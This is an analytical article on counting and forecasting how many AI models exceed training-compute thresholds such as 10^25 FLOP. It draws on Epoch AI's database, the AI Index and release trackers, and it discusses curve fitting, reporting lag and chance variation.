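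The Commission's enforcement work has not yet produced a public count either. Its AI Office gained powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, and the Commission hasn't said who received them. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. This suggests that well over 30 companies provide general-purpose models in the EU, since others had already complied or were in talks with the AI Office. But the duty to publish a summary applies to all general-purpose models, so the figure is little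 help in estimating how many are above 10^25 FLOP.

If the Commission publishes its list, it will be a valuable check on outside estimates, though it won't match a count by compute because of the Act's exemptions and designations. A forecaster could still compare it, model by model, with Epoch AI's data and might learn, for example, whether o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

### Choosing a dataset

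Until then, most counts will come from Epoch AI's database or from publications based on it. The full database is the broadest source, but it includes many models unrelated to the frontier, such as small systems that Epoch AI collected while researching other subjects. Of the 3,731 models in the database in autumn 2026, Epoch AI had marked 1,128 as notable and 521 as possibly above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI describes its coverage as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, fair for those from 2010 to 2018, and sparse for anything earlier. Coverage of audio and other specialised fields is less complete in all periods. These gaps should matter little for a count of models above 10^25 FLOP, because almost all known models above that threshold work with language or video.

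The gaps are much larger at lower thresholds. According to Epoch AI, only 84 of the 156 notable models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025 had a specific compute estimate. Filtering the notable models by compute would therefore have found about a quarter of the 324 or more models known to exceed that threshold. Epoch AI warns that its projections, which use this narrower group, could be too low by a factor of four or more for models two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier. The problem is smaller near the frontier, where almost all models are notable, but many of them still lack a compute figure.

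For this reason, Epoch AI also flags models with no compute estimate if the available evidence suggests they exceed 10^23 FLOP. It noted in 2024 that a count without these models would leave out ones as prominent as Claude 3 and Sora. The downloadable data includes the flag, but the interactive graph shows only models with a value to plot, so counting points on the graph gives a lower number than counting entries in the file.

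The AI Index uses Epoch AI's data on notable models, so it is not an independent source. Stanford HAI took the data from a snapshot of 12 February 2026 and says the dataset is "not a census of all AI models". The index is useful for comparing countries and companies, but it does not count models by compute. It lists 19 notable OpenAI models for 2025, more than the 14 general-purpose language models OpenAI released under separate names that year, so the 19 must include other kinds of model, and probably several that share a base training run. Counting base runs above a compute threshold therefore requires checking the individual entries.

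Even counting the entries in a downloaded file can go wrong. DataHub says that its March 2026 copy of the full database has about 21,600 rows, but Epoch AI reported 3,545 models three months later. Probably, many entries contain abstracts and notes with line breaks, and DataHub counted lines of text instead of models. A program that reads the file as a table and counts distinct model names avoids the mistake.

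## How the counts have grown up to 2026

Since 2020, the number of models above any fixed amount of training compute has risen steeply. The number released each year close to the current frontier has gone up and down without a clear trend. The table below compares the main series. All but the last row come from Epoch AI's data, either directly or through Kumar and Manning and Stanford HAI. The last row comes from Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a write-up of one person's release tracker.

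| What is counted | Type | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP, notable models with a compute estimate | cumulative | 2 | 9 | 29 | 54 | | 84 (May) | |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, all known models | cumulative | 5 | | 32 | | 221 (October) | at least 324 (May) | 521 (autumn) |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, notable models with a compute estimate | cumulative | 0 | 3 | 8 | 19 | | | |
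| Above 10^25 FLOP | cumulative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 to 24 | 33 (mid-year) | at least 34 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | cumulative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | at least 3 | at least 3 |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest model | annual | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 | at least 20 | at least 6 (to July) | |
| Notable models of any size | annual | 50 | 78 | 91 | 119 | 98 | 95 | |
| Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index | annual | | | | | 7 | 9 | 9 (to early September) |
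| Product releases, Keenable | annual | | | | 21 | 55 | 85 | 55 (to July) |

### Above 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP

Kumar and Manning don't say whether their observed counts for 2020 to 2023 are annual or cumulative, but the counts only make sense as cumulative totals. They give 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP for 2023, but Epoch AI found only 44 notable base models of any size that were released that year and had a compute estimate.

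In October 2024, Epoch AI counted a total of 5 models above 10^23 FLOP by 2020 and 32 by 2022, in each case three more than Kumar and Manning. The three extra models are probably old game-playing systems, because Kumar and Manning removed DeepMind's AlphaGo family as outliers, and the first models to exceed 10^23 FLOP, two of them in 2017, were built to play games. The totals may be this close partly by luck, since Epoch AI's also include models that aren't notable.

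Subtracting each cumulative total from the next gives the annual counts. Above 10^23 FLOP, 7 notable models came out in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 25 in 2023. The cumulative total grew 27-fold in three years, tripling each year on average, but the number of new models rose by only a quarter between 2022 and 2023. Above 10^24 FLOP, the annual counts are 3, 5 and 11, which is closer to a steady doubling.

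Notable models are a shrinking share of all models above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI counted over 40 releases of any kind above that threshold in 2023, while Kumar and Manning counted 25 notable ones. The full count rose by more than 100 in the seven months before May 2025. The count of notable models with a compute estimate reached 84 by that month, having risen by 25 in 2023 and by 30 in the next 17 months. Someone who followed only the notable models would conclude that growth had slowed sharply.

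Even the full count is a poor guide to the pace of releases. The total of 221 in October 2024 includes 94 models whose compute Epoch AI could not confirm, and the 521 counted in autumn 2026 are models that may exceed the threshold. The total rose by about 14 a month between October 2024 and May 2025, and by about 12 a month between May 2025 and autumn 2026. The models Epoch AI added to its database included older ones, so these rates depend on how much its staff searched as well as on how many models developers released.

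### Above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP can be turned into an annual series by sorting the models by date.

| Period | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 4 |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o1, Sora, Veo 2, Grok-2, Llama 3.1-405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2, Inflection-2.5, GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro, Aramco Metabrain | 17 |
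| January to May 2025 | Grok-3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Pangu Ultra, Llama 4 Behemoth | 12 |

The pace rose from 1.4 models a month in 2024 to 2.4 a month in early 2025. Epoch AI described the 2024 pace as "roughly two" a month, which is a little higher than the rate for the models that ended up on its list.

A few models could be counted in either of two years because they were announced in one and released in the next. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 and released it to the public in February 2024. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The choice of date can change an annual count by one or two, which is a large difference when the count is 4.

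The sorted list has 21 models by the end of 2024, while Kumar and Manning give 24. A difference in dates probably explains most of the gap. Kumar and Manning cite an April 2025 post in which Epoch AI reported that six new models in two months had brought the total to 30. That puts the total at 24 in mid-February 2025, when at least one model from the new year was already out. The sorted list also has 30 models by 24 April 2025. The end-2024 count is therefore more likely to be 21 or 22 than 24.

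Only a few models exceeded each new compute threshold in the first year that any did. Leaving aside the old game-playing systems, 2 models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in that first year, 3 exceeded 10^24 and 4 exceeded 10^25. The first year for 10^26 was 2025, when 3 models are known to have exceeded it. In the second year, 7, 5 and 17 models exceeded the three lower thresholds, respectively. The increase was much larger at 10^25, partly because the list for that threshold includes models with no numerical estimate, and partly because the largest known training run barely grew between late 2023 and early 2025, which gave other developers time to catch up.

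### The latest totals

Nobody has published a trustworthy total for late 2026. Since Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, the best available figures are lower bounds.

At least 34 models have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, counting the 33 listed models and Grok 4. The true number must be much higher. Even if developers had just kept to the 2024 pace of 17 models a year after May 2025, the total would have been close to 60 by the end of November 2026.

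The missing models include GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. They score higher than o3 on Epoch AI's capability index, and their developers had more hardware by then. Adding them by the same reasoning that put o3 on the list would raise the count to 37. However, algorithmic progress makes that reasoning weaker for newer models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 may share a base training run.

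The known models above 10^26 FLOP are Grok-3 (February 2025), Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025). The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative and, unlike the other two, rests mainly on comparison with other models. The estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4, 4.6×10^26 and about 5×10^26 FLOP, are so close that Grok 4 may be the result of further training on Grok-3's base run. If it is, a strict count of base runs that leaves out Claude Opus 4 would include only Grok-3's. If the informal estimates for Claude Mythos and OpenAI's "Spud" are right, the count of models is at least 5.

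Even the starting point of this series has changed. Kumar and Manning's figure for April 2025 was two models. A month later, Epoch AI called Grok-3 the first, and no other model on its list that was out by April has an estimate that high. The second model had presumably received a lower estimate in the meantime. Starting from one model instead of two in April 2025 gives a very different growth rate from the same later data.

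### Close to the frontier

Counting only models with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute gives a flatter series. Kumar and Manning counted 7 new models within one order of magnitude of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Within half an order of magnitude, or about a third of the largest model's compute, the counts are 3, 4, 5 and 5. Within one and a half orders of magnitude, they are 11, 27, 22 and 17. In the two wider bands, the count peaked in 2021 and then fell, even as the number of models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 9 to 54.

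The series can be roughly extended with Epoch AI's list. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the largest model throughout 2024, so the threshold was 5×10^24 FLOP. All 17 models from that year's list were above it, as were at least three that Epoch AI places under 10^25 FLOP: Llama 3-70B, Qwen-2.5 72B and Yi Lightning. The total is therefore at least 20, or at least 17 if o1, Sora and Veo 2 are left out to match Kumar and Manning, who used only models with numerical estimates.

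Grok-3 then raised the line to 4.6×10^25 FLOP in February 2025. Gemini 2.0 Pro came out about two weeks earlier, so it counts under the old line. From its release until July, six models clearly qualify: Gemini 2.0 Pro, Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4 is only just above the line, with a speculative estimate of 5×10^25 FLOP. GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Veo 3 might also qualify, but there are no numerical estimates of their compute.

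The near-frontier count probably peaked in 2024, when the largest known model stayed the same all year, and it fell when one developer trained a much larger one. These swings mostly reflect the timing of the largest training run, so they are a poor measure of how many companies were building large models.

Epoch AI somewhat disagrees that this series is flat. It estimates that the number of notable models near the largest training run has grown 11% a year since 2010, a rate that would double the count in six to seven years, but it calls the trend weak. The median count over the whole period is 3 a year, well below Kumar and Manning's figures, mainly because the period includes the 2010s, when there were far fewer large models. Growth of 11% is also much slower than the average tripling in the number of models above 10^23 FLOP.

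The two kinds of count diverge because the frontier moves so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. At that rate, a fixed threshold set at the training compute of the largest model equals only a tenth of the largest model's compute 17 months later. From then on, a count using that threshold includes every new model near the frontier and a growing number of smaller ones.

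### Notable models and product releases

Stanford HAI's AI Index counts notable models of any size. The total rose from 33 in 2014 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. These totals come from a chart of how developers made their models available, and Stanford HAI warns that they may not match other totals exactly because some models have no recorded access type. The report's text also gives 95 for 2025.

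Stanford HAI treats the latest fall as real, writing that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. But a drop of three models from 98 is very small when models are still being added to the dataset. The earlier drop, from 119 to 98, is 18% and harder to dismiss, though some 2024 models may also have been missing when Stanford HAI took the data, just over a year after 2024 ended.

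Keenable's tracker shows the opposite trend. It records one frontier release every 17.4 days in 2023, every 6.6 days in 2024 and every 4.3 days in 2025, or about 21, 55 and 85 releases a year. Another 55 came out in the first seven months of 2026. Keenable annualises that to roughly 94, only about a tenth more than in 2025.

The tracker's numbers are weaker evidence than Epoch AI's. One person decides what to include, and a tracker filled in after the fact can easily miss minor releases from 2023, which would exaggerate the growth. The upward trend is still believable because the tracker counts products, not base training runs. Releases could have quadrupled between 2023 and 2025 even if the number of new base models grew much more slowly.

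### Capability records

By a provisional tally, models set 7 new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024, 9 in 2025 and 9 in 2026 through early September. Developers often release several versions of a model on one day, and more than one of them can beat the old record. If records set on the same day are counted as one, the totals are 6, 7 and 6.

With almost four months of 2026 left, both counts were on course to pass their 2025 totals. The growth is still modest, perhaps because a count of record-setting models excludes those that only match the leader.

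The scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* show how much depends on tiny differences.

| Model | Release date | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.33 | 148.01 to 152.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 150.25 | 148.79 to 152.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.93 | 146.57 to 152.57 |

GPT-5 set a record, and two months later GPT-5 Pro beat it by a third of a point. GPT-5.1 then scored 0.08 points below GPT-5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.4 points below it. The uncertainty ranges of the last three models overlap almost completely, so their order could easily change when Epoch AI adds new benchmark results. Only two of the four models set records, but all four came within half a point of the best score at the time, so four is the better count of models at the frontier of capability in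 late 2025.

### Why recent years look low

The counts for the last year or two in most of these series will rise as Epoch AI finds more models. Epoch says it generally adds major models within two weeks of release and others later, when its staff review the literature. Of the 95 notable models that the AI Index lists for 2025, 87 come from industry alone and only one from academia alone. The academic count is the most likely to grow, as papers gather citations. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their analysis because of this lag, after noticing that the data for that year had few small models compared with earlier years.

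The decline in Epoch AI's counts of notable models has appeared in later years as the data aged, as it would if reporting lag caused it, whereas a real decline would stay in the same year. In May 2025, the count of notable models with compute estimates had been falling slightly since 2021. In a copy of the database from a year earlier, Epoch AI found that the fall in notable models began before 2021. As of February 2026, the AI Index's count of all notable models peaked in 2023. The comparison is rough because the three series aren't identical. Epoch AI believes that the fall is mostly due to coverage, but that some of it could be real.

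The AI Index also shows the lag directly. Its 2025 edition gave the United States 40 notable models for 2024 and China 15. The 2026 edition gives them 50 and 30 for 2025, and says both numbers are lower than the year before. The 2024 figures must therefore have risen to at least 51 and 31 by the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI confirms in a footnote that Epoch AI keeps adding new and historic models.

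Comparing the two editions gives a simple correction. Insurers use the same approach to estimate how many claims from the past year they have yet to receive:

revision factor = later count for a past year ÷ first count for that year

corrected count = first count for the latest year × revision factor

For the United States, the revision factor is at least 51 ÷ 40, or about 1.28, which would raise the 2025 count from 50 models to about 64. If the same factor held for the whole world, the 95 notable models of 2025 would become about 121. The factor is at least 31 ÷ 15, or about 2.1, for China, and at least 82 ÷ 55, or about 1.5, for the two countries together. Applying the combined factor to the 2025 world total would give about 142.

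It is fairer to compare the first counts for 2024 and 2025, since each was made when the year's data was only a few months old. The corrected figure for 2025 shouldn't be compared with the current 98 for 2024, which will also rise further. Using first counts, the apparent decline becomes an increase, from 40 models to 50 in the United States and from 15 to 30 in China.

This probably overstates the growth. Epoch AI now runs a weekly automated search for new releases and may have become better at finding models, especially Chinese ones. Better searching would raise the 2024 count retroactively but the 2025 count from the start, so a correction based on the old lag would add models to 2025 that are already counted. Changes to the notability criteria cause a similar problem. If Epoch AI applied its $1 million cost test to some 2024 models only after Stanford HAI had taken the data for its 2025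 edition, part of the rise from 40 to 51 came from that test rather than from lag. I would treat 95 as a floor for 2025 and 142 as a generous estimate, with the true count more likely in the lower half of that range.

Both counts in a revision factor also have to use the same definition. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models for 2023, while the AI Index gives 119 notable models for the same year. Much of this 1.7-fold difference comes from models that share a base run.

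For models above 10^23 FLOP, a forecaster can make the comparison with Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2025), which charts Epoch AI's annual counts. The site keeps dated copies, including one from June 2025 and one from April 2026. Dividing the 2024 count in the April 2026 copy by the 2024 count in the June 2025 copy gives the revision factor for a year first counted about six months after it ended. The June 2025 copy marks the 2025 data as incomplete, but the April 2026 copy marks only the 2026 data. A reader could easily take the 2025 count in the later copy as final, though it was then no older than the 2024 figures that Kumar and Manning had thought too incomplete to use.

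The correction works less well near the frontier, where the delay comes from estimating compute. Epoch AI might add a closed model within two weeks but take months to estimate its training compute. In October 2024, it wrote that "a few models" probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Its mid-2025 list includes at least 17 such models released by October 2024. Epoch AI may have written "a few models" some months before it last updated the page, but most of the gap comes from estimates it made later.

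Revisions can also lower the counts at these thresholds, as happened with the second model above 10^26 FLOP. If a developer never discloses enough for an estimate, its model is missing from both the old copy and the new one, so the revision factor is 1 even though the count is incomplete. Developers of the largest closed models have usually disclosed too little since mid-2025, so multiplying the 34 known models above 10^25 FLOP by a factor from earlier years would not give a sensible total for 2026. Adding up the probabilities that each later release is above the threshold would work better.

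## Extending the count series directly

The simplest way to forecast a count is to fit a curve to past counts and extend it. This requires no data on chips, spending or electricity, but it assumes that whatever drove past growth will drive future growth in the same way. With series as short as these, the choice of curve often affects the forecast more than the data do.

### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

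Most forecasters choose among three curves. In the formulas below, N is the count, N₀ is the count at the start and t is the number of years since then.

linear: N = N₀ + a × t

exponential: N = N₀ × g^t

logistic: N = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

In linear growth, the count rises by the same number, a, every year. For a cumulative count, this means developers release a constant number of qualifying models each year, which is a reasonable assumption if the number of developers and their pace are fairly stable.

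In exponential growth, the count rises by the same factor, g, every year. Assuming this is defensible while the causes of growth are compounding, as training compute has been, and no limit is near. An exponential can't describe how a count begins, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. An exponential for models above 10^25 FLOP can therefore only start in 2023, when the first ones appeared.

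Logistic growth looks exponential at first, is fastest at time m, when the count reaches half the ceiling K, and then levels off towards K. The parameter r sets how quickly this happens. The curve suits quantities with a natural limit, such as the share of new notable models that exceed 10^25 FLOP, which can't go above 100%. It is a poor choice for a cumulative count, because the total levels off only if developers stop releasing qualifying models. K is also hard to estimate, because very different values fit the data almost equally well until growth has clearly slowed.

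Fitting annual counts and adding them up is usually safer than fitting cumulative totals. Each cumulative total contains all the earlier ones, so the series looks smooth and almost any rising curve seems to fit it well.

### Two data points above 10^25 FLOP

Kumar and Manning give 4 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023 and 24 by the end of 2024. The increase is 20 models, or a factor of six. All five rules in this table reproduce both totals exactly.

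| Rule | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers release 20 models every year (linear) | 44 | 64 |
| The annual count rises by 16 each year | 60 | 112 |
| Logistic growth with a ceiling of 100 | 71 | 95 |
| The annual count grows fivefold each year | 124 | 624 |
| The cumulative count grows sixfold each year (exponential) | 144 | 864 |

Two data points are too few to choose between these rules. A straight line and an exponential each have two adjustable numbers, so both can fit any two rising points exactly, and a third point is needed to show which is wrong. The logistic curve has three adjustable numbers and fits the two points with any ceiling above 24. "Exponential" is also ambiguous, since applying exponential growth to the annual count instead of the cumulative one lowers the 2026 figure by 240 models.

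Epoch AI's list of 33 models, which ends in late May 2025, offers a third point. The end-of-2024 count of 24 is probably too high, since Epoch AI's list has 21 models by then. Starting from 21, the linear path reaches 28 by the end of May and the exponential path reaches 42, so the actual count of 33 falls between them. Starting from 24, the linear path reaches 32 and the sixfold path reaches 51, so the linear path would appear to fit much better. Replacing 24 with 21 also cuts the exponential forecast for the end of 2026 from 864 to 579.

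The history of lower thresholds is a better guide than either curve. Among notable models with compute estimates, the cumulative count above 10^23 FLOP grew by a factor of 4.5 in 2021, 3.2 in 2022 and 1.9 in 2023. Above 10^24 FLOP, the factor fell from 2.7 in 2022 to 2.4 in 2023. If the count above 10^25 FLOP grew in its third year by a factor between 2.4 and 3.2, it would have risen from 24 models to between 57 and 77 by the end of 2025. Two thresholds are a small sample, but both suggest growth faster than linear and slower than exponential. Kumar and Manning's forecast has the same shape, with yearly factors falling from 1.96 in 2025 to 1.41 in 2028.

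### Epoch AI's fits to notable models

Longer series allow a proper test of the curves. Epoch AI fitted several curves to the annual number of notable base models, both for all such models and for those with a compute estimate.

| Models fitted | Period | Growth | Projected annual count for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a compute estimate | 2010 to 2024 | 3 to 4 more each year | 68 |
| With a compute estimate | since 2010 | 18% a year | 140 or 162 |
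| All notable base models | since 2010 | 12% a year | 155 |
| With a compute estimate | 2010 to 2021 | 25% a year | 310 |

A count growing at 12% a year doubles in about six years, at 18% in about four and at 25% in about three. The 25% rate comes from excluding the years after 2021, on the assumption that the decline since then is entirely due to reporting lag. Excluding those three years nearly doubles the projection for 2030.

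Epoch AI gives two projections at 18% annual growth. Compounding from the 2023 count of 44 models gives 140. Epoch AI uses the higher projection, 162, in its larger forecasting model. That figure probably continues the fitted curve, which would have to pass through about 51 models in 2023. Anyone extending a trend has to choose whether to start from the latest count or from the curve. The latest count is the better start unless it is below the curve only because data are missing, in which case the curve is better.

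The growth rates of 12% for all notable base models and 18% for those with a compute estimate can't both continue for long, because the subset would become larger than the whole in 2032. Part of the 18% must come from a rise in the share of models with an estimate. That share may now be falling, since developers disclose less than they used to.

Whether a linear or an exponential curve fits better depends on the starting year. Epoch AI compared the two fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how poorly a curve fits the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, so a lower score is better. For 2010 to 2024, the linear fit scored 59 and the exponential 71. For 2000 to 2024, the exponential scored 112 and the linear 124. (Scores for different periods can't be compared, because longer series generally score higher.) Both curves have two adjustable numbers, so the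 penalties are equal and the difference in scores reflects only the quality of fit. In each period, the 12-point gap means that the data are about 400 times as probable under the better curve, which would normally be enough to choose between them.

The counts from the early 2000s explain the reversal. With them included, the series stays nearly flat for a decade and then climbs, which an exponential fits better than a straight line. In the shorter period, reporting lag favours the straight line because it lowers the last few counts and makes growth seem to slow. Epoch AI chose the exponential for its main projection, partly because the number of AI publications has also grown exponentially, and kept the linear fit for its low scenario. This seems reasonable, though it rests on a judgement about the field rather than on the scores.

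A straight line and an exponential fit Stanford HAI's totals of notable models for 2014 to 2025 almost equally well. The least-squares line rises by 7.3 models a year and misses the actual total by about 12 models in a typical year. The exponential grows by 12% a year and misses by about 13. Extended to 2028, the line gives 129 models and the exponential gives 163.

### Chance variation in small counts

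Even a forecaster who knew the underlying rate of releases would not predict the count exactly. If models come out independently of each other at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows the Poisson distribution. With an expected count of λ, the probability of exactly n releases is:

P(n) = λ^n × e^(−λ) ÷ n!

The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is the square root of λ. If the expected count is 20 models a year, close to the 2024 pace above 10^25 FLOP, the standard deviation is 4.5 and the count will be between 13 and 28 in roughly 90% of years. A rise from 16 models to 24 could therefore happen with no change in the underlying rate.

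Chance affects small counts proportionally more than large ones. Developers released 4 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2023, but an underlying rate of 9 a year would produce 4 or fewer about one time in 18. If the true rate was 9, the rise to about 20 in 2024 was closer to a doubling than to the fivefold increase in the raw counts. The exponential forecast of 864 models depends on treating the 2023 count of 4 as the true rate.

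The same reasoning weakens the evidence for a decline in notable models. For annual counts of about 100, the difference between two years has a standard deviation of about 14 or 15. Chance could easily explain the fall of 3 models in 2025, and even the fall of 21 in 2024 is only 1.4 standard deviations.

Actual releases are not independent. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 set off a run of announcements by its rivals. Epoch AI's table of models on its capability index dates Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 to 24 November and GPT-5.2 to 11 December. It also lists releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 February 2026, and by six developers between 16 and 24 April: Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

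Clustering, where one event adds several models at once, widens the range because the total depends on fewer independent events. Suppose a forecaster expects 20 models a year. If they arrive independently, following a Poisson distribution, the 90% range is 13–28. If they always arrive in pairs, and the number of pairs follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 10, the range is 10–30. For groups of four, it is 8–36. A developer creates such a group when it launches a family of models on one day, and a new generation of chips could create one if several developers start using it at the same time.

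Moving a planned launch by a few weeks to answer a rival changes monthly counts a great deal, but it changes an annual count only if the launch crosses into another year. Some developers also release models on a fairly regular schedule, which makes annual counts steadier than the Poisson distribution implies.

The record suggests that the wider ranges are closer to the truth. Stanford HAI's totals average 67 models a year, and Poisson variation alone would give a typical deviation of about 8. The actual deviation from the best straight line is about 12, so the variance is more than double the Poisson value. Reporting lag and fitting the wrong curve probably account for some of the excess. A forecaster can allow for it with the negative binomial distribution, a common alternative to the Poisson with a second parameter for extra spread.

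### Developers times releases per developer

A count can also be split into two parts:

annual count = active developers × releases per developer

Grouping Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP by developer shows that the two parts have behaved very differently.

| Period | Active developers | Models per developer | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 2024 | 11 | 1.5 | 17 |
| January to May 2025 | 6 | 2.0 | 12 |

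Nearly all of the growth in 2024 came from new entrants. The number of developers almost quadrupled, while the number of models per developer rose by about a sixth. In early 2025, fewer developers released more models each, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 9 of the 12 models. The companies driving growth had clearly changed, although five months is too short to show that the other developers had given up.

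The split also shows how unrealistic the sixfold curve is. The curve requires 120 new models in 2025 and 720 in 2026. At the 2024 rate of 1.5 models per developer, about 80 developers would have had to train models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and more than 450 in 2026. If the number of developers had stayed at 11, each would have had to release 11 models in 2025 and 65 in 2026. With 11 developers, the linear forecast of 20 models a year requires only slightly fewer than two models from each.

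Releases are just as concentrated among notable models of all sizes. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google, 11 from Alibaba and 7 from Anthropic, together about half of the world total of 95. The 20 organisations in the tally averaged 4.5 models each, with a median of 3. If OpenAI had released as few as Anthropic, the total would have been 83. One company's decision about how many versions to release can therefore change the total by more than a year of trend growth.

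Release intervals show how quickly these decisions are changing. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and mid-July 2026, treating one company's same-day launches as a single release. The average number of days between releases fell steeply.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to mid-July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 29 | 14 | 8 |
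| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |

Segreto attributes the fall in the overall interval between releases largely to a "composition effect", meaning that more companies began releasing models. His numbers only partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic made about half of the releases in each of the three periods, so their faster pace accounts for about half of the increase since 2024. The other half came from five other developers, and it is less clear how much of their share came from new entrants and how much from faster releases.

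Segreto's 2026 intervals may be too short. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's 2025 releases are 55 days apart on average, matching his figure. But the releases from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 are 39 days apart on average, not the 29 he gives. He probably left out the 73-day gap that spans the new year, which affects the average more when a year has had only a few releases. He also writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, although Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark from April 2026.

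SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), an online analysis, leaves out minor versions and so gives a slower pace. It puts the yearly rate in mid-2026 at 6 releases for Anthropic, 5 for OpenAI, 4 for Google, 2 for DeepSeek and none for Meta, though the Meta count again misses Muse Spark. Segreto's intervals imply roughly twice as many releases for the top two companies, about 13 a year for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI. Both counts show these two companies releasing models more frequently over time.

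Not every developer is speeding up. SwiftAlerts found that Google's pace was flat until a burst in the second quarter of 2026, and that DeepSeek's was steady throughout. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.1 after 55 days and GLM-5.2 after another 70. By 23 November, 160 days later, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared GLM 5.4 with its predecessors, Z.ai had released two more versions, an average of one every 80 days.

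A single curve fitted to the overall interval hides these differences. Segreto notes that if the interval keeps halving each year, the industry will release a new frontier model every day by about 2029, or one a week from each of seven developers. When he extends each company's own trend instead, Anthropic reaches a daily pace around 2031 and OpenAI in 2033, while Google reaches it in 2029 or never, depending on which year's trend continues. He also points out that companies sped up partly by releasing small updates between major models, a change they can make only once.

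A release rate is useful in a forecast only if it uses the same definition of a model as the count. Small updates often add nothing to a count of base training runs, and most don't advance the frontier either. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024. Segreto counts 59 flagship releases from the start of that year to mid-July 2026, so fewer than a third took the lead.

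Splitting the count into the number of developers and the number of models per developer lets a forecaster set a separate range for each. Suppose 10 to 20 developers will release an average of 1.5 to 3 base models each above 10^25 FLOP in some future year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 14 developers and 2.1 models each, or 30 models in total. If the two parts vary independently, they are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, so the range for the total is about 18 to 49. If they rise and fall together, because heavy investment both attracts new developers and speeds up existing ones, the range is 15 to 60.

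## Forecasting counts from total training compute

A forecaster can also start from the compute available for training and estimate how many models it would produce. Kumar and Manning did this in April 2025 for the years up to 2028. They projected the training compute of all released models in each year, chose a size for the largest one, and divided the total among models of different sizes. This method requires more assumptions than extending a curve, but a forecaster can examine each assumption separately and replace it when better data appear.

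### How the method works

The calculation begins with all the compute used for AI, whether for training, research or serving customers. Kumar and Manning assume that it grows by about 4.1 times a year. This is an average of two growth rates in which the slower one counts three times as much:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

Dean (2025) estimated the slower rate in *Compute Forecast* as background for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The faster rate, 6.3-fold a year, is higher even than the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI finds in the training compute of frontier language models.

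Only some of this compute trains models that developers release. Kumar and Manning put that share at 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The drop slows growth in training compute only in 2027. If total compute rises 4.1 times, from 100 units in 2026 to 412.5 in 2027, training compute rises 3.1 times, from 40 units to about 124.

The size of the largest model depends on the largest-model share, which is the fraction of a year's total training compute for released models that went into the largest one. Kumar and Manning draw this share at random between 0.05 and 0.5. If training a year's released models takes 10^27 FLOP in total, the largest would take between 5×10^25 and 5×10^26 FLOP.

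A simple function divides the compute among models of different sizes:

A(m) = m^k

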